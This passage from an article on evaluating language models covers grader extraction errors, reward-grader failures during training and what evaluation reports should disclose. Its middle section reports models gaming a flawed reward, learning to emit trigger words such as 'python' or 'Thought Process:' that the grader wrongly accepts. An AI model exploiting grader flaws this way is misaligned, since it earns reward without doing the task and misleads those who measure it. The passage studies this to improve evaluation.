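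Grader C's result is also misleading. The trained model often left out the box, and Math-Verify's default extraction missed answers such as "Answer: Evelyn", which are neither boxed nor numerical. Zhou added a second pass that reads the "Answer:" line. After training, this pass recovered 129 of Qwen3-8B's 4,000 responses and 219 of Qwen3-14B's, but it added at most 0.73 points to the scores from before training.

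With the second pass, Qwen3-8B's score after training becomes 96.2%, less than a point below its score before training. Qwen3-14B's becomes 96.5%, which turns its apparent loss of 3.5 points into a gain of one to two points. Grader C stayed the same, but it missed correct answers at a different rate after the models were trained. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader's error rates on responses from both before and after training, just as they would for two different models.

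### When the grader also supplies the reward

During training, a grader's errors can also change what the model learns. Random errors mostly slow learning, because the model can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared to 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models are less robust to reversed rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

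False acceptances do lasting harm if the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment, the grader accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% under a sound grader. In another, a model judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Using a trusted grader for some training steps can prevent such a collapse, but the model may keep producing the trigger.

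A model can also learn strange habits in training when its grader rejects correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its grader rejected correct answers in English. If the same grader scores the finished model, it will reward those habits. The final evaluation should therefore use a different grader, and a person should read some of the responses.

### What to report

A report should include enough detail for someone else to reproduce the score and to see how much it depends on the procedure.

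| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts, including the system message, chat template and solved examples | Placeholder text alone raised one model's score by 19.4 points |
| Extraction rule, as code | On the same ARC-Challenge responses, different extractors showed anything from a 1.8-point loss to a 30.6-point gain |
| Grader, with its version and settings | A second extraction pass added 5.5 points to one model's Math-Verify score |
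| Number of unreadable responses, and how the score counts them | Gemma-4 scored 100% or 0.2% depending on this choice |
| Spread of scores over prompts and repeated runs | A lead smaller than the spread may not last |
| Grader's error rates for each model | A grader can miss more correct answers from one model than from another |
| Stored responses | Other people can re-score them without running the model again |

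The report should also give the sampling settings, token limit and stop sequences. For commercial models, Berriche and colleagues recommend adding the exact model name and the date of the run, because providers can change a model while keeping its common name. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers who train models to measure the grader's error rates at the start and end of training. Lyu recommends reporting how many of the untrained model's answers the extractor can read, which anyone can check before training begins.

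Current practice falls well short of this. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in the documentation of each of the eight benchmarks, and that documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 results on multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training subject, three of which had no explanation of how the evaluators obtained the answers. Among the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues listed, the number of responses per question ranged from one to 64, and the maximum response length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

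A full disclosure doesn't have to be long. For the example of 1,000 questions used earlier, it could read:

> The model answered 702 of 1,000 questions correctly (70.2%). We counted 11 unreadable responses as wrong, including seven that had reached the token limit. The standard deviation of the score across 12 prompt templates was 1.1 points. Two people labelled 400 responses without seeing the grader's marks. From their labels, we estimate that the grader has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 99% for this model. The prompts, settings, grading code and responses are in the attached files.

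Responses often repeat the question, so publishing all of them can reveal a private benchmark to developers who might train on it. Berriche and colleagues sent their total scores and settings to a public database but withheld the individual questions, partly because of the risk of misuse. An evaluator with a private benchmark can instead publish the extracted answers and marks and let an independent auditor read the full responses.
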